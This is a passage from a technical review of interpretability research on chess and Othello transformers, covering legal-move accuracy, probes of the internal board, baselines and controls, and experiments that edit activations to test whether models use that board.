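| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The average human game in the test has 69 moves, and the average random game has 328. A drop in accuracy on full-length random games could therefore result from unfamiliar positions, from games much longer than those in training, or from both. To separate these effects, Walker and Lyons built a second random test in which every game has the same length as one of the human games. They worked from the longest human game to the shortest, each time taking the shortest unused random game that was long enough and cutting it to the required length.

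Gated DeltaNet shows why this was necessary, with the lowest accuracy on full-length random games but the second highest on random games of equal length. On the full-length games, it gets all 64 squares right in 87.44% of positions but both counters right in only 65.92%. Between moves 240 and 260, its exact-state accuracy falls to 13%, although 98.6% of its individual labels are still correct, or all but about one per position. Much of its apparent failure to track the game comes from miscounting when the counters reach numbers that seldom or never occur in human games.

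Matching the lengths removes most of the drop, but a difference remains. The transformer makes a mistake in 0.04% of positions from human games and 2.62% of positions from random games, about 65 times as often. It tracks 99.61% of human games from start to finish without an error, compared with 76.62% of random ones.

Walker and Lyons rule out unseen moves as the cause of the errors on random games, because the same 1,968 combinations of squares and promotions occur in the random games and the training set. They also rule out memorised sequences as the reason for the networks' success on human games. About 17% of the test games' opening sequences, counted at every length, also occur in training, but accuracy on the unseen ones is still between 99.93% and 99.98%. The remaining errors on random games must come from familiar moves in unfamiliar combinations.

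Larger networks depend less on familiar play. At 18 million parameters, the transformer scores 99.86% on human games and 92.51% on random games of the same length. Doubling its size to 37 million parameters raises its score on human games by only 0.1 points but removes nearly two-thirds of its errors on random games, so a test on human games alone would barely show the improvement.

These networks learned from human games alone, yet they reconstruct between 96.6% and 99.0% of random positions at familiar lengths. Shortcuts based mainly on typical human positions could not reach this accuracy. The lower error rate on human games still suggests that the networks rely partly on what is typical, though random positions may simply be harder to track. Testing a network trained on random games on both kinds would help separate these explanations, but Walker and Lyons did not train one.

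Their training also supplies the correct board after every move, which a next-move predictor has to infer on its own. The results therefore show that human games are varied enough for a model to learn how the pieces move, but not that a model can learn this from next-move training alone.

### Finding a legal move on a given board

The network of Mészáros and colleagues has 270 million parameters and receives a text description of the current position, including the contents of every square, so it never has to reconstruct the board. The training positions come from 10 million Lichess games. For each position, the target is the move rated best by Stockfish, a chess program, so the network learns strong play from a program instead of human choices. Its output is not restricted to legal moves.

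Before training, the researchers removed the 2.5 million positions in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. This left 525 million positions for training and a set of clearly unfamiliar ones for testing. They also tested on Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled, and on artificial boards crowded with white knights and rooks.

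| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| More pieces of one type than at the start | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.7% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% |
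| Crowds of knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

On most of the unfamiliar boards, the network makes only a few illegal moves, even where its choices no longer resemble Stockfish's. On the crowded boards, it picks Stockfish's move only 2% of the time, but its move is legal 90% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network has learned more of the game's structure than one would expect from statistical pattern matching alone. The gap between these two rates supports their conclusion, because a network that could only recall suitable moves should make more illegal moves as the quality of its play falls.

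The score for Chess960 starting positions is weaker evidence than it looks. The pawns stand on their usual squares, so all 16 opening pawn moves are legal however the back row is arranged. A network that ignored the board and always played d2d4 would score 100%.

An appendix counts the network's moves in these 959 positions. The network played d2d4 or c2c4 in 695 of them, while Stockfish played them in only 267, so the network evidently carried over its usual openings from ordinary chess. In all, it made 851 pawn moves and 74 knight moves. The remaining 34 moves match the number of illegal moves implied by the 96.45% score, so almost a third of its non-pawn moves (34 of 108) were illegal. The network had learned habits that happen to be legal in every Chess960 starting position, and it was much less reliable when legality depended on the unfamiliar back row.

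Full games are a better test because the network has to handle many kinds of position. It made legal moves 99.92% of the time in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. The variants reduced its playing strength more than its rate of legal moves. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish or a related program, it came third of six players in standard chess, fifth in Chess960 and last in Horde.

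Mészáros and colleagues also tracked the total probability the network assigned to legal moves during training. It rose to nearly 1 on both ordinary puzzles and those with unfamiliar pieces, and they describe this as learning to identify all the legal moves. But the network could reach that total by putting nearly all the probability on one legal move.

These results seem much more favourable than Balogh and Jelasity's mostly because they are counted per move rather than per game. The network that receives the board makes a legal move 99.36% of the time in Chess960, or about one illegal move in 156. If errors were independent, it would get through a game of 40 moves without an illegal one only about 77% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity's human-trained model fails in 10.7% of games against a random opponent, or roughly once in every 240 replies. The two tests are not equally hard, but the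 error rates are of the same order. Balogh and Jelasity's much higher failure rates come from games against an opponent that searches for mistakes, which Mészáros and colleagues did not use.

The amount of training data is also similar. Their network processed about 2.6 billion positions, and Balogh and Jelasity's largest human-trained model processed about 3.4 billion moves. It has three times as many parameters, which may help, as greater size did in Walker and Lyons's experiment.

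Giving the network the board position as input should make legal moves easier to find, because it removes errors from misplacing pieces. If the strongest attack rarely succeeded against such a network, the likely weakness in models that receive only moves would be faulty reconstruction of the board. The attack needs only the model's move probabilities, so a researcher could run it without retraining the network.

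Some errors would probably remain. All four illegal moves on the puzzles with unfamiliar pieces involved a pinned piece, one that cannot move because it shields its own king from attack. Of the 342 puzzles with a pinned piece, the network avoided this mistake in the other 338. Its input included the position of every piece each time, so the four errors came from misapplying the rules, not from losing track of the board.

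## Evidence from reading the board out of the network

To apply the flanking rule, Othello-GPT has to compute the disc colours from the list of moves. Researchers can check whether it does with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as the colour of the disc on e5, from the network's activations. Li and colleagues trained probes on both Othello-GPT models and recovered the board much more accurately from the synthetic model than from the championship model.

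### How a probe is trained and scored

The procedure for a single square and a single layer has five steps:

1. Give the network the first moves of a game and save the 512 activations that the layer produces at the most recent move.
2. Replay the same moves with an ordinary Othello program to find out whether the square is empty, black or white.
3. Repeat this for many positions and set a fifth of them aside.
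4. Train the probe on the rest to predict the state of the square from the 512 numbers, while the network itself stays fixed.
5. Count how often the probe is wrong on the positions set aside.

Li and colleagues compared two types of probe. With x for the 512 activations, each turns them into three probabilities:

```
linear probe:      softmax(W x)
nonlinear probe:   softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))
```

The W's are tables of weights that training adjusts, and softmax converts three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. In the linear probe, each score is a weighted sum of the activations. The nonlinear probe first computes intermediate sums and replaces the negative ones with zero (the ReLU step), which lets it combine facts in ways that a weighted sum can't.

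The simplest baseline is to guess "empty" for every square. Li and colleagues give its error rate as 52.95% in one place and 47% in another. The higher figure is right, because an average of 30 of the 64 squares are empty after moves 1 to 59 of a full game, which makes the guess correct about 47% of the time and wrong about 53%.

The probe accuracy that Li and colleagues report may be slightly too high. They assign individual positions to the training and test sets at random, so two nearly identical boards from the same game could end up in different sets. Cao and colleagues avoid this by assigning whole games.

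### The board in the two original models

The table gives the lowest error rate Li and colleagues found in any layer. The last column gives the nonlinear probe's error rate as an average number of misread squares.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Squares misread per board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% | about 16 |
| Championship model | 23.6% | 9.4% | about 6 |
| Synthetic model | 20.4% | 1.7% | about 1 |

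The untrained network does far better than the constant guess because random processing preserves some information about which moves have occurred. Whether a square is filled depends only on whether its token is in the list of moves. A probe that identified every filled square but guessed the colour of each disc at random would be wrong on half the filled squares, or about 26.5% of all squares. That is close to the untrained network's error rate, so the other scores should be judged by how much they improve on it.

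If nearly all the remaining errors concern disc colours, the nonlinear probe gets the colour right for about 97% of discs in the synthetic model and 82% in the championship model. The championship model therefore contains a good deal of information about colours that the untrained network lacks. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model can have near-perfect legality and near-perfect board readings and still have memorised sequence statistics, and they cite the championship model's failures on the detour and move-order tests. But that model isn't near-perfect on either measure, since 5.17% of its predictions are illegal and its probe error is 9.4%.

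The network predicts an illegal move only about one time in twenty, even though the probe misreads six squares per board. Many discs don't affect whether a given move is legal, and any legal move counts as correct, so the network could misplace some discs and still pass. It may also encode more about the board than the probe can read, or choose typical moves that happen to be legal. The two error rates aren't enough to tell which of these matters most.

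The nonlinear probe's error changes differently across the layers of the two models. In the synthetic model, it falls from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, then rises to 4.6% after the last. In the championship model, it is lowest after the fourth layer and rises to 12.4% after the last. The later layers may be used less for representing the board and more for choosing a good move. The model may also have had too few training games to learn how to improve its reading of the board any further.

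Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how long each had been in its current state. Probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed neither recently nor too long ago. Recently changed squares include discs that have just flipped, and knowing the move list helps least with these.

### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler explanation. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these labels swap after every turn.

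A small calculation shows why this defeats a linear probe for black and white. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Suppose a linear probe computes the score am + bp + c and answers "black" when it is positive and "white" when it is negative. To be right in every case, it needs

```
 a + b + c > 0     black disc, Black to move
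−a − b + c > 0     black disc, White to move
 a − b + c < 0     white disc, White to move
−a + b + c < 0     white disc, Black to move
```

Adding the first two lines gives c > 0, and adding the last two gives c < 0, so no choice of weights satisfies both, even though m and p together determine the colour. A nonlinear probe can combine m and p, which may be how Li and colleagues' probes succeeded.

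When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the probes read the synthetic model's board almost perfectly:

| Probe of the synthetic model | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

At 99.6% accuracy, the probe misreads about one square in every four boards. Because it only takes weighted sums, it has little ability to compute the flips itself, so the network must have done most of that computation. A similar linear probe could also identify which discs had flipped on the latest move. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flips and false alarms, was 97.1 out of 100.

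Nanda and colleagues used only the synthetic model, so these figures do not show how well the labels "mine" and "yours" work for the championship model. The black-and-white labels probably caused part of that model's 23.6% error with a linear probe, since the nonlinear probe cut the error to 9.4%. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" would show how much of the remaining 9.4% comes from the network and how much from the probe.

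Even the synthetic model doesn't always seem to compute the whole board before it computes the legal moves. For each layer, Nanda and colleagues checked whether the probe read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final prediction step to the layer's activations and checked whether the N most probable squares were the N legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and did so more often as the game went on. This was still true when they required the probe to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the discs that make each move legal.

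Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use simpler calculations late in a game, when most empty squares are legal. This would be a heuristic learned from games played without strategy. However, the probes become less accurate near the end of a game, and a probe can miss information that the network has computed in another form.

### How a probe can succeed through correlation

A probe is trained to predict labels and will use anything in the activations that helps. After ten moves the corners are nearly always empty, so a network that recorded only the move number would let a probe label them correctly. Nanda and colleagues measured how accurate such guesses can be by choosing the most common state for each square at each move number, based on 60,000 training games. This frequency baseline is right 61.8% of the time.

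| Method | Squares labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Always guess "empty" | about 47% |
| Use the move number and square | 61.8% |
| Know which squares are filled, guess colours | about 73% |
| Nonlinear probe, untrained network | 74.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, championship model | 90.6% |
| Nonlinear probe, synthetic model | 98.3% |
| Linear "mine" and "yours" probe, synthetic model | 99.6% |

The third row is a calculation, and the figures come from different sets of games, so small gaps mean little. Nanda and colleagues also report that their linear probe gets only 34% to 37% right on an untrained network. This baseline looks too low, because a trained probe should at least learn to answer "empty" every time, which would score 47%. Li and colleagues' untrained network is a more demanding baseline.

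The frequency baseline comes from random games. A frequency baseline might do better on expert games, which repeat a few openings many times, so the championship model's score should be compared with a baseline from those games.

Other shortcuts could do better than either. Suppose a network recorded who placed each disc but ignored every flip. Black opens with f5, which turns e5 black, and White replies d6, which turns d5 white. The shortcut gets both flipped discs wrong but the other 62 squares right, for an accuracy of 97%. It would do worse later in the game, when more discs have flipped, though it would always be right about corners. A probe's average score over the whole board can therefore be high despite errors on the discs that require the flanking rule.

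Expert games create a further problem, because recognising the opening helps a network predict expert moves. Even if the network recorded only which opening was played, a probe trained on the same games could learn which board usually goes with each opening and read out the right colours. The probe would still do well on held-out expert games that followed familiar lines.

Three controls address different parts of this problem:

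- A frequency baseline shows how much of the board the move number and square give away. Nanda and colleagues ran one for the synthetic model.
- A control task replaces the true labels with ones that the network has no reason to compute. For Othello, a researcher could label boards using a false rule in which discs flip along rows and columns but never diagonally. If a probe read this false board as accurately as the real one, the probe would be doing the computing.
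- A change of games shows whether a probe depends on expert habits. A researcher would train it on the championship model's activations in expert games and test it on random ones.

The published comparisons by Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues include neither the control task nor the change of games. The comparison with an untrained network partly substitutes for a control task. The nonlinear probe had the same capacity when applied to that network but still misread a quarter of the squares, so it could not reconstruct the flips from scrambled moves on its own.

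If a probe failed after the change of games, the cause could be the probe or the network. Training another probe on random games, with the championship model still fixed, would help to separate them:

| Expert-trained probe, tested on random games | Random-trained probe, tested on random games | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The network tracks the board in both kinds of game |
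| Inaccurate | Accurate | The first probe relied on expert patterns, or the network stores unfamiliar boards differently |
| Inaccurate | Inaccurate | The network loses track of the board outside expert play |

In chess, Walker and Lyons's networks performed well after a similar change from human to random games, but their training had included the correct board.

Cao and colleagues ran a sharper test on the synthetic model. They selected 1,000 positions in which the next move flips exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move that leaves the disc alone. The two versions have the same history, move number and player, so a frequency baseline would give nearly the same answer for both. But the probe's log-odds for the disc's owner differed by about 14, so the flip multiplied the odds of one owner over the other by more than a million.

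This rules out the move number as the source of the reading. A network could still have learned that a particular move usually flips a particular disc. To exclude that, a researcher would have to compare games where the move flips the disc with games where the same move doesn't.

### Comparing networks without board labels

Yuan and Søgaard object that probes can rely on spurious correlations and do not show how a network arranges information overall. They therefore compared the activations of different language models directly, without giving the method any information about the board.

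They took the activations that two models produced in their final layers for the same games. They then looked for a matrix W, a table of weights, that turns one model's activations F₁ into the other's, F₂:

```
choose W to make ‖W F₁ − F₂‖ as small as possible
```

In the supervised version, the method is given pairs of activations from the same point in the same game, drawn from 1,000 games. In the unsupervised version, it starts without these pairs. A second network classifies each set of activations by the model it came from, and the method adjusts W until the two models' activations are hard to distinguish. Yuan and Søgaard scored the result by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and zero when they are perpendicular.

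| Training games | Supervised similarity | Unsupervised similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Championship | 69.2% to 90.3% | 76.2% to 96.1% |
| Synthetic | 74.2% to 93.1% | 72.6% to 97.2% |

These ranges cover seven pairs of models. Yuan and Søgaard take the high scores as evidence that language models learn the board, and they consider this evidence stronger than the evidence from probes.

The method uses no board labels, so it avoids the objection that the labels create the board representation. But it doesn't show that the models share a representation of the board, because two networks that recorded only the move number and the last few moves could also align closely. Similarity scores for untrained networks, or for networks trained to ignore disc colours, would show how much agreement to expect without a board representation.

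The choice of models further weakens the interpretation. Yuan and Søgaard aligned versions trained on only 20,000 games, which had one-move error rates of about 15% to 18% on championship games and 27% to 38% on synthetic games. Models that predict illegal moves this often can hardly all represent the board accurately and use it well, yet their similarity scores are high.

These error rates are also useful for a different reason, because they compare expert and random play at the same number of games. The small version of GPT-2, without earlier language training, gives a typical picture:

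| Training games | Championship error | Synthetic error |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% |
| Full championship set (about 112,600) | 5.6% | – |

With 20,000 games, all seven models made fewer errors when trained and tested on expert games than on random ones. GPT-2 trained on 200,000 random games still had more than twice the error rate of GPT-2 trained on the full championship set. This is strong evidence that the result of Othello-GPT's original comparison depended heavily on the size of the synthetic set. The results are not evidence that expert games teach the rules better, because each model was tested only on the kind of games it was trained on, and experts concentrate on fewer moves, which makes a legal move easier to guess.

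After 2 million random games, GPT-2 still had an error rate of 10.4%, whereas Baldwin measured 0.2% after 5 million. A gap that large suggests that the training procedures also differed, so comparing the two figures requires some caution.

Models trained on the full championship set without earlier language training failed 21.9% to 28.1% of the time when they had to predict two moves in a row. If their errors were independent, their one-move error rates of 3.6% to 5.7% would lead to failure on only about 7% to 11% of two-move predictions. The models evidently have trouble updating the position after their own move, and similarity between two models' activations cannot reveal this problem.

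### Boards that allow the same next moves

A probe's average accuracy can conceal another weakness. Some discs have no effect on the next move but matter later. In this position Black is to move, and only the top edge matters:

```
a1   b1   c1   d1   e1   f1
.    ○    ●    ?    ●    .

● black disc    ○ white disc    . empty square
```

Black can legally play a1 whatever the colour of d1, because the new disc and the one on c1 enclose b1. After that move, White can play f1 and enclose e1 only if d1 is white, since the line from f1 otherwise contains no white disc. A network that recorded only what it needed for Black's move could discard the colour of d1 and then be wrong about whether f1 is legal on the next turn.

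The group that ran the move-order tests on Othello-GPT returned to this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They test a model's inductive bias, the kinds of function it tends to learn from a few examples. They repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets whose labels depend on the true state, then compare how it extends each set of labels to new inputs.

For example, a researcher might give different labels to two boards with the same legal moves. A model that had kept the boards separate should be able to generalize the two labels differently, while one that had merged them would tend to give both boards the same label. Unlike a probe, this test shows which distinctions the model makes readily, because the model has little data from which to learn new ones.

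In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) summarise the Othello result as evidence that the network's model of the game is fragile, especially for boards with the same legal next moves. They then ask why a network should represent the discs that differ between such boards at all.

Researchers trained a transformer on random Othello games and divided the squares in each position into those that affect the set of legal next moves and those that don't. Linear probes read the relevant squares more accurately than the irrelevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The probes still read the irrelevant squares better than chance, so the network had not merged all boards with the same legal moves into one representation.

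To explain this, Rofin and colleagues separated the training signal into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that use the current activations through attention. The shared part comes from using the same parameters at every move, so a calculation learned for one position in the sequence also runs at others.

They trained the network twice with the same starting values and the same order of games. On the second run, they calculated how much each part of every update moved the network towards its final representation of a square. Positive numbers mean that the signal helped to produce the representation, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

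| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the next move, the direct signal is indistinguishable from zero, but the other two parts are positive. The network learns the colour of d1, for example, mostly because a later move may depend on it and because the same calculation is useful elsewhere.

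This suggests how expert games could weaken a network's internal board without teaching it any false rule. Under random play, every disc that affects legality eventually influences a move. In expert games, a disc may matter only for an early X-square move that experts almost never choose, in which case the network gets very little direct signal about the disc's colour. Signals from other positions might compensate, but Rofin and colleagues trained only on random games, so their measurements do not show how much.

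Sorting the championship model's probe errors in the same way would make its 9.4% error rate much easier to interpret. Errors on discs that affect no legal move would be fairly harmless at that turn. Errors mainly on discs that determine whether neglected moves are legal would suggest the influence of expert play.

### Reading whether a move is legal

Besides the colours of the discs, a network may record whether a move broke the rules. Cao and colleagues tested this on the synthetic model by replacing one move in a legal game with an illegal one. They kept the earlier moves the same and read the activations at the replaced move, after the sixth of the network's eight layers.

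A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy. Another probe sorted moves into four classes: legal moves, moves to occupied squares, moves that enclose nothing, and moves that only the opponent could make. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, although a program could detect these by checking for a repeated token.

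The comparison controls for the earlier moves and the move number. The probe also could not distinguish the move played from another legal move in the same position, which is a useful check. But some illegal moves are unusual for their stage of the game. A classifier given only the square and the move number would show how many violations could be detected from those alone.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. With zₜ for the activations at move t, it measures the length of the step from the previous move:

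```
step length = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖
```

The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that move number in legal games, and treats a run of unusually short steps as a sign of a violation. Its AUROC is about 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing, so a randomly chosen illegal move scores higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time. At the threshold that best balances the two types of error, the detector catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones.

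A sparse autoencoder raises the AUROC to about 0.75, but the scores for legal and illegal moves still overlap considerably. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a learned set of 8,192. The test keeps the rest of the original game after the replaced move, even when those later moves no longer fit the new board, and the detector's score includes a few of them.

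Cao and colleagues' figure of 7.1% for illegal moves at move 58 seems to conflict with the synthetic model's top-1 error rate of 0.01%. A caption describes it as a next-token probability, but their appendix defines it as a cumulative total over the game:

```
chance of an illegal move by move t = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₜ)
```

Each p is the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves at that turn. A cumulative chance of 7.1% after 58 moves corresponds to an average of only about 0.13% per move. Part of the rise during the game occurs simply because every additional move adds another chance of an error.

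The remaining difference arises because the top-1 error rate doesn't count small probabilities on illegal squares. Cao and colleagues also generated 1,000 games by sampling moves from the network's probabilities, and 11.5% contained an illegal move. The cumulative calculation gives a lower figure, 7.1%, partly because it excludes games after their first illegal move and turns on which a player must pass.

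The legality probes and the detector might respond to a move's low probability under the model instead of its illegality. The synthetic model gives every legal move about the same probability, so improbable moves and illegal moves are nearly the same set. The championship model also gives many legal moves a low probability. Running the detector on that model with moves that experts favour, legal moves that they avoid and illegal moves would therefore separate the two explanations. If the detector flagged the avoided moves as often as the illegal ones, it would be detecting departures from expert play. If it flagged only the illegal ones, the championship model would still represent the difference between legal and illegal moves, although its move probabilities largely hide it.

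## Evidence from editing the network's internal board

An accurate probe shows that a network's activations contain the board, but not that the network uses it to predict moves. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a network that has a readable board but doesn't use it. The network, about the size of Othello-GPT, was trained on a version of Othello in which enclosed discs never flip. Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so each square always receives the same colour. A linear probe read this board perfectly, but editing a disc's colour in the activations barely changed the network's predictions, because the filled squares alone determine which moves are legal.

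To test whether a network uses its internal board, a researcher can change the activations that a probe uses to identify a disc, let the network finish computing, and check whether its predictions change as the rules require. In the pair of positions that differ only in d1, for example, an edit that turns d1 from black to white should remove a1 from the predicted moves. The move list stays the same, so predictions based on a shortcut that uses only the move number and the filled squares should not change.

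### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues developed this test for Othello-GPT, using their nonlinear probes:

1. Give the network the first moves of a game and stop after a chosen layer.
2. Pick a square and the colour it should have on the edited board.
3. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the 512 activations at the most recent move, in small steps, until the probe reports the new colour.
4. Run the next layer on the changed activations, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
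5. Compare the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board.

The third step uses gradient descent, the method that trains the probe, but with the roles reversed. Training changes the probe's weights to fit the board, whereas the edit changes the activations x to fit a different board:

```
x ← x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board with respect to x)
```

Here α sets the size of each step. The procedure uses only the board and never tells the network which moves should become legal.

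The later layers need editing too, because their attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, where the activations still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc after the fifth layer, and the sixth layer flipped it back. Edits worked best when they started at the fourth layer. Starting earlier disturbs layers that do not yet represent the board reliably. Starting very late leaves too few layers to compute the new legal moves.

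To score the edits, Li and colleagues took the N most probable squares, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They added the illegal squares in this list to the legal squares missing from it:

| Edited boards | Average error without the edit | Average error after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 unreachable by legal play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

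Each illegal square in the list replaces a legal one, so the errors after an edit come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means the network identified all the legal moves in at least 94% of the reachable cases. The same calculation gives at least 97% for the unreachable cases.

These scores belong to the model trained on synthetic games. Li and colleagues do not name the model beside the main results, but in their appendix they discuss the benchmark in terms of the synthetic model. They edited the championship model only to draw the saliency maps described below and report no benchmark score for it. The championship model's low error rate without edits and its probe's 9.4% error do not show how much its predictions depend on its internal board.

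### Boards that no game can reach

The unreachable boards are stronger evidence against mimicry than the reachable ones because no legal game leads to them, so neither the expert nor the random training games could have included them. The synthetic model predicted the legal moves on these edited boards at least as accurately as on reachable ones. A network that relied on memorized positions might have predicted moves that suit the most similar board from training.

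But a board can be unreachable as a whole and still consist of ordinary lines. A move's legality depends on at most eight lines, and each of them may have appeared many times in the training data. The result therefore makes memorization of whole boards an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a heuristic that handles common lines correctly and fails on rare ones.

The reachable set may also include unreachable boards. Brodjian and colleagues note that the implementation by Li and colleagues does not guarantee that a reachable board stays reachable after a disc is flipped. They therefore checked their own edits with an exhaustive search over games. Of 1,000 boards with one flipped disc, 441 were reachable and 555 were not, and the search could not settle the other four.

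The score for each edit covers only the squares whose legality the flip changes, and ranges from −1 if the network's predictions match the original board to +1 if they match the edited one. Without an edit, the network scored −0.93. Three different editing methods scored between +0.79 and +0.84 on both reachable and unreachable boards. Reachability evidently makes little difference to a network trained on random games under the standard rules.

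### Simpler edits

Nanda and colleagues found that the synthetic model records discs as "mine" and "yours", which let them edit the model's internal board with a single addition in each layer instead of gradient descent. For each square, a linear probe has one direction in the activations for "mine", one for "yours" and one for "empty". They added a multiple of the "mine" direction to turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, and added the "empty" direction to erase a disc.

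| Edit to the synthetic model | No edit | Gradient descent | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The measure is the same as before. Erasing a disc is a demanding test because in ordinary Othello an occupied square never becomes empty again, and its token stays in the move list. A network that avoided occupied squares only by checking the list for repeats would still avoid the erased square, even where the edited board made it a legal move.

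Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 positions from late in the game, where the network sometimes finds the legal moves in an earlier layer than it finds the complete board. The average error was still only 0.112, so the network seems to use disc colours late in the game too, even if it also has simpler heuristics. The low error is somewhat weaker evidence if flipping one disc changes fewer legal moves when most empty squares are legal.

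Baldwin found that editing a single layer could be enough to change the network's predictions. In one example, flipping two discs after the fourth layer removed the newly illegal moves from the predictions and gave the newly legal ones about the same probability as the other legal moves. Other edits had side effects. Flipping the corner A1 also flipped B2 in the network's internal board, and the network then gave too little probability to a legal move that depended on B2. The predictions matched the board the probe decoded after the edit, but not the one Baldwin had intended.

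This happens because the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlap. The network's own representations of the two squares may overlap, or the probe may have learned that the state of B2 helps predict A1. In the second case, the spurious correlation is in the probe rather than the network.

Baldwin also replaced the whole board at once by running the linear probe backwards. This converted a board from a different game into a full set of 512 activations, which replaced the network's own after one chosen layer. In about 28,000 such tests, the error was lowest when the replacement came after the fourth or fifth layer. In the example shown, the network still separated legal moves from illegal ones fairly clearly, though less well than without the edit. A network that chose its moves mainly from the recent move list should have continued to predict moves for the original game.

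Another of Baldwin's edits could test whether forced passes explain some of the championship model's illegal predictions. After the first layer, the edit changed the activations that record whose turn it is, which caused later layers to compute a different board. In the example, the network predicted the legal moves for the other player plus two illegal ones. If applying this edit to the championship model after a pass made its illegal predictions legal, the errors would come from losing track of the turn and not from the flanking rule.

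### When a readable board resists editing

A successful edit shows that the activations it changed affect the prediction. A failed edit is harder to interpret, as Brodjian and colleagues' tests of other game variants show. These variants change where a player may place a disc, whether enclosed discs flip, or both. In the "adjacent" versions, a player may place a disc on any empty square that touches one of their own discs. The networks all had the same architecture, and each trained on 18 million random games.

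The researchers compared a linear edit, a gradient edit like the original one, and an inverse map. An inverse map is a small network that learns to turn a board into activations, which then overwrite the original ones after a single layer. Probe skill runs from 0, for always giving each square's most common state, to 1 for a perfect reading:

| Rules | Linear probe skill | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
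|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes read the boards accurately in every row, but all three edits work well only on the network trained on standard Othello. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of whether a researcher can change the board.

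The third row shows why a failed edit doesn't prove that a network ignores the board. Legal moves in this version still depend on the colours of the discs, and the network predicts them almost as well as possible. When Brodjian and colleagues fitted the inverse map only to activations from the point in the game where they made the edit, its score rose from −0.03 to +0.86. The network used colours in a form that the general-purpose edits could not change reliably.

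The last row is different because colour never varies independently of the square in the training games, so learning what would happen if it did would not help the network predict moves in them. Expert games may create weaker versions of this problem. If a disc on d3 is nearly always black at move 8 of a popular opening, a network can predict the next moves well without computing the disc's colour. In the championship model, an edit to d3 might then fail at that point but succeed in less familiar positions.

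The choice of layer also matters. In standard Othello, the linear edit and the inverse map worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth onwards. By then the network has already begun to turn the board into a set of legal moves. The last layer, which Balogh and Jelasity tested in their chess models, was probably too late for the same reason.

### Editing a chess model trained on human games

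Training on human games can still produce an internal board that responds to edits, at least in chess. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on the move records of 94 million Lichess games. Its predicted moves were legal 99.9% of the time. In nearly 500,000 tests, they used a linear probe to erase a piece from the internal board, usually the one the model was most likely to move, and added up the probability the model assigned to legal moves.

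| Edit | Board used for scoring | Probability on legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 99.7% |
| None | Piece erased | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | Piece erased | 88.8% |

The direction of the edit mattered, not only its size. A random edit of the same size left the model's first choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, compared with 0.05% for the probe edit.

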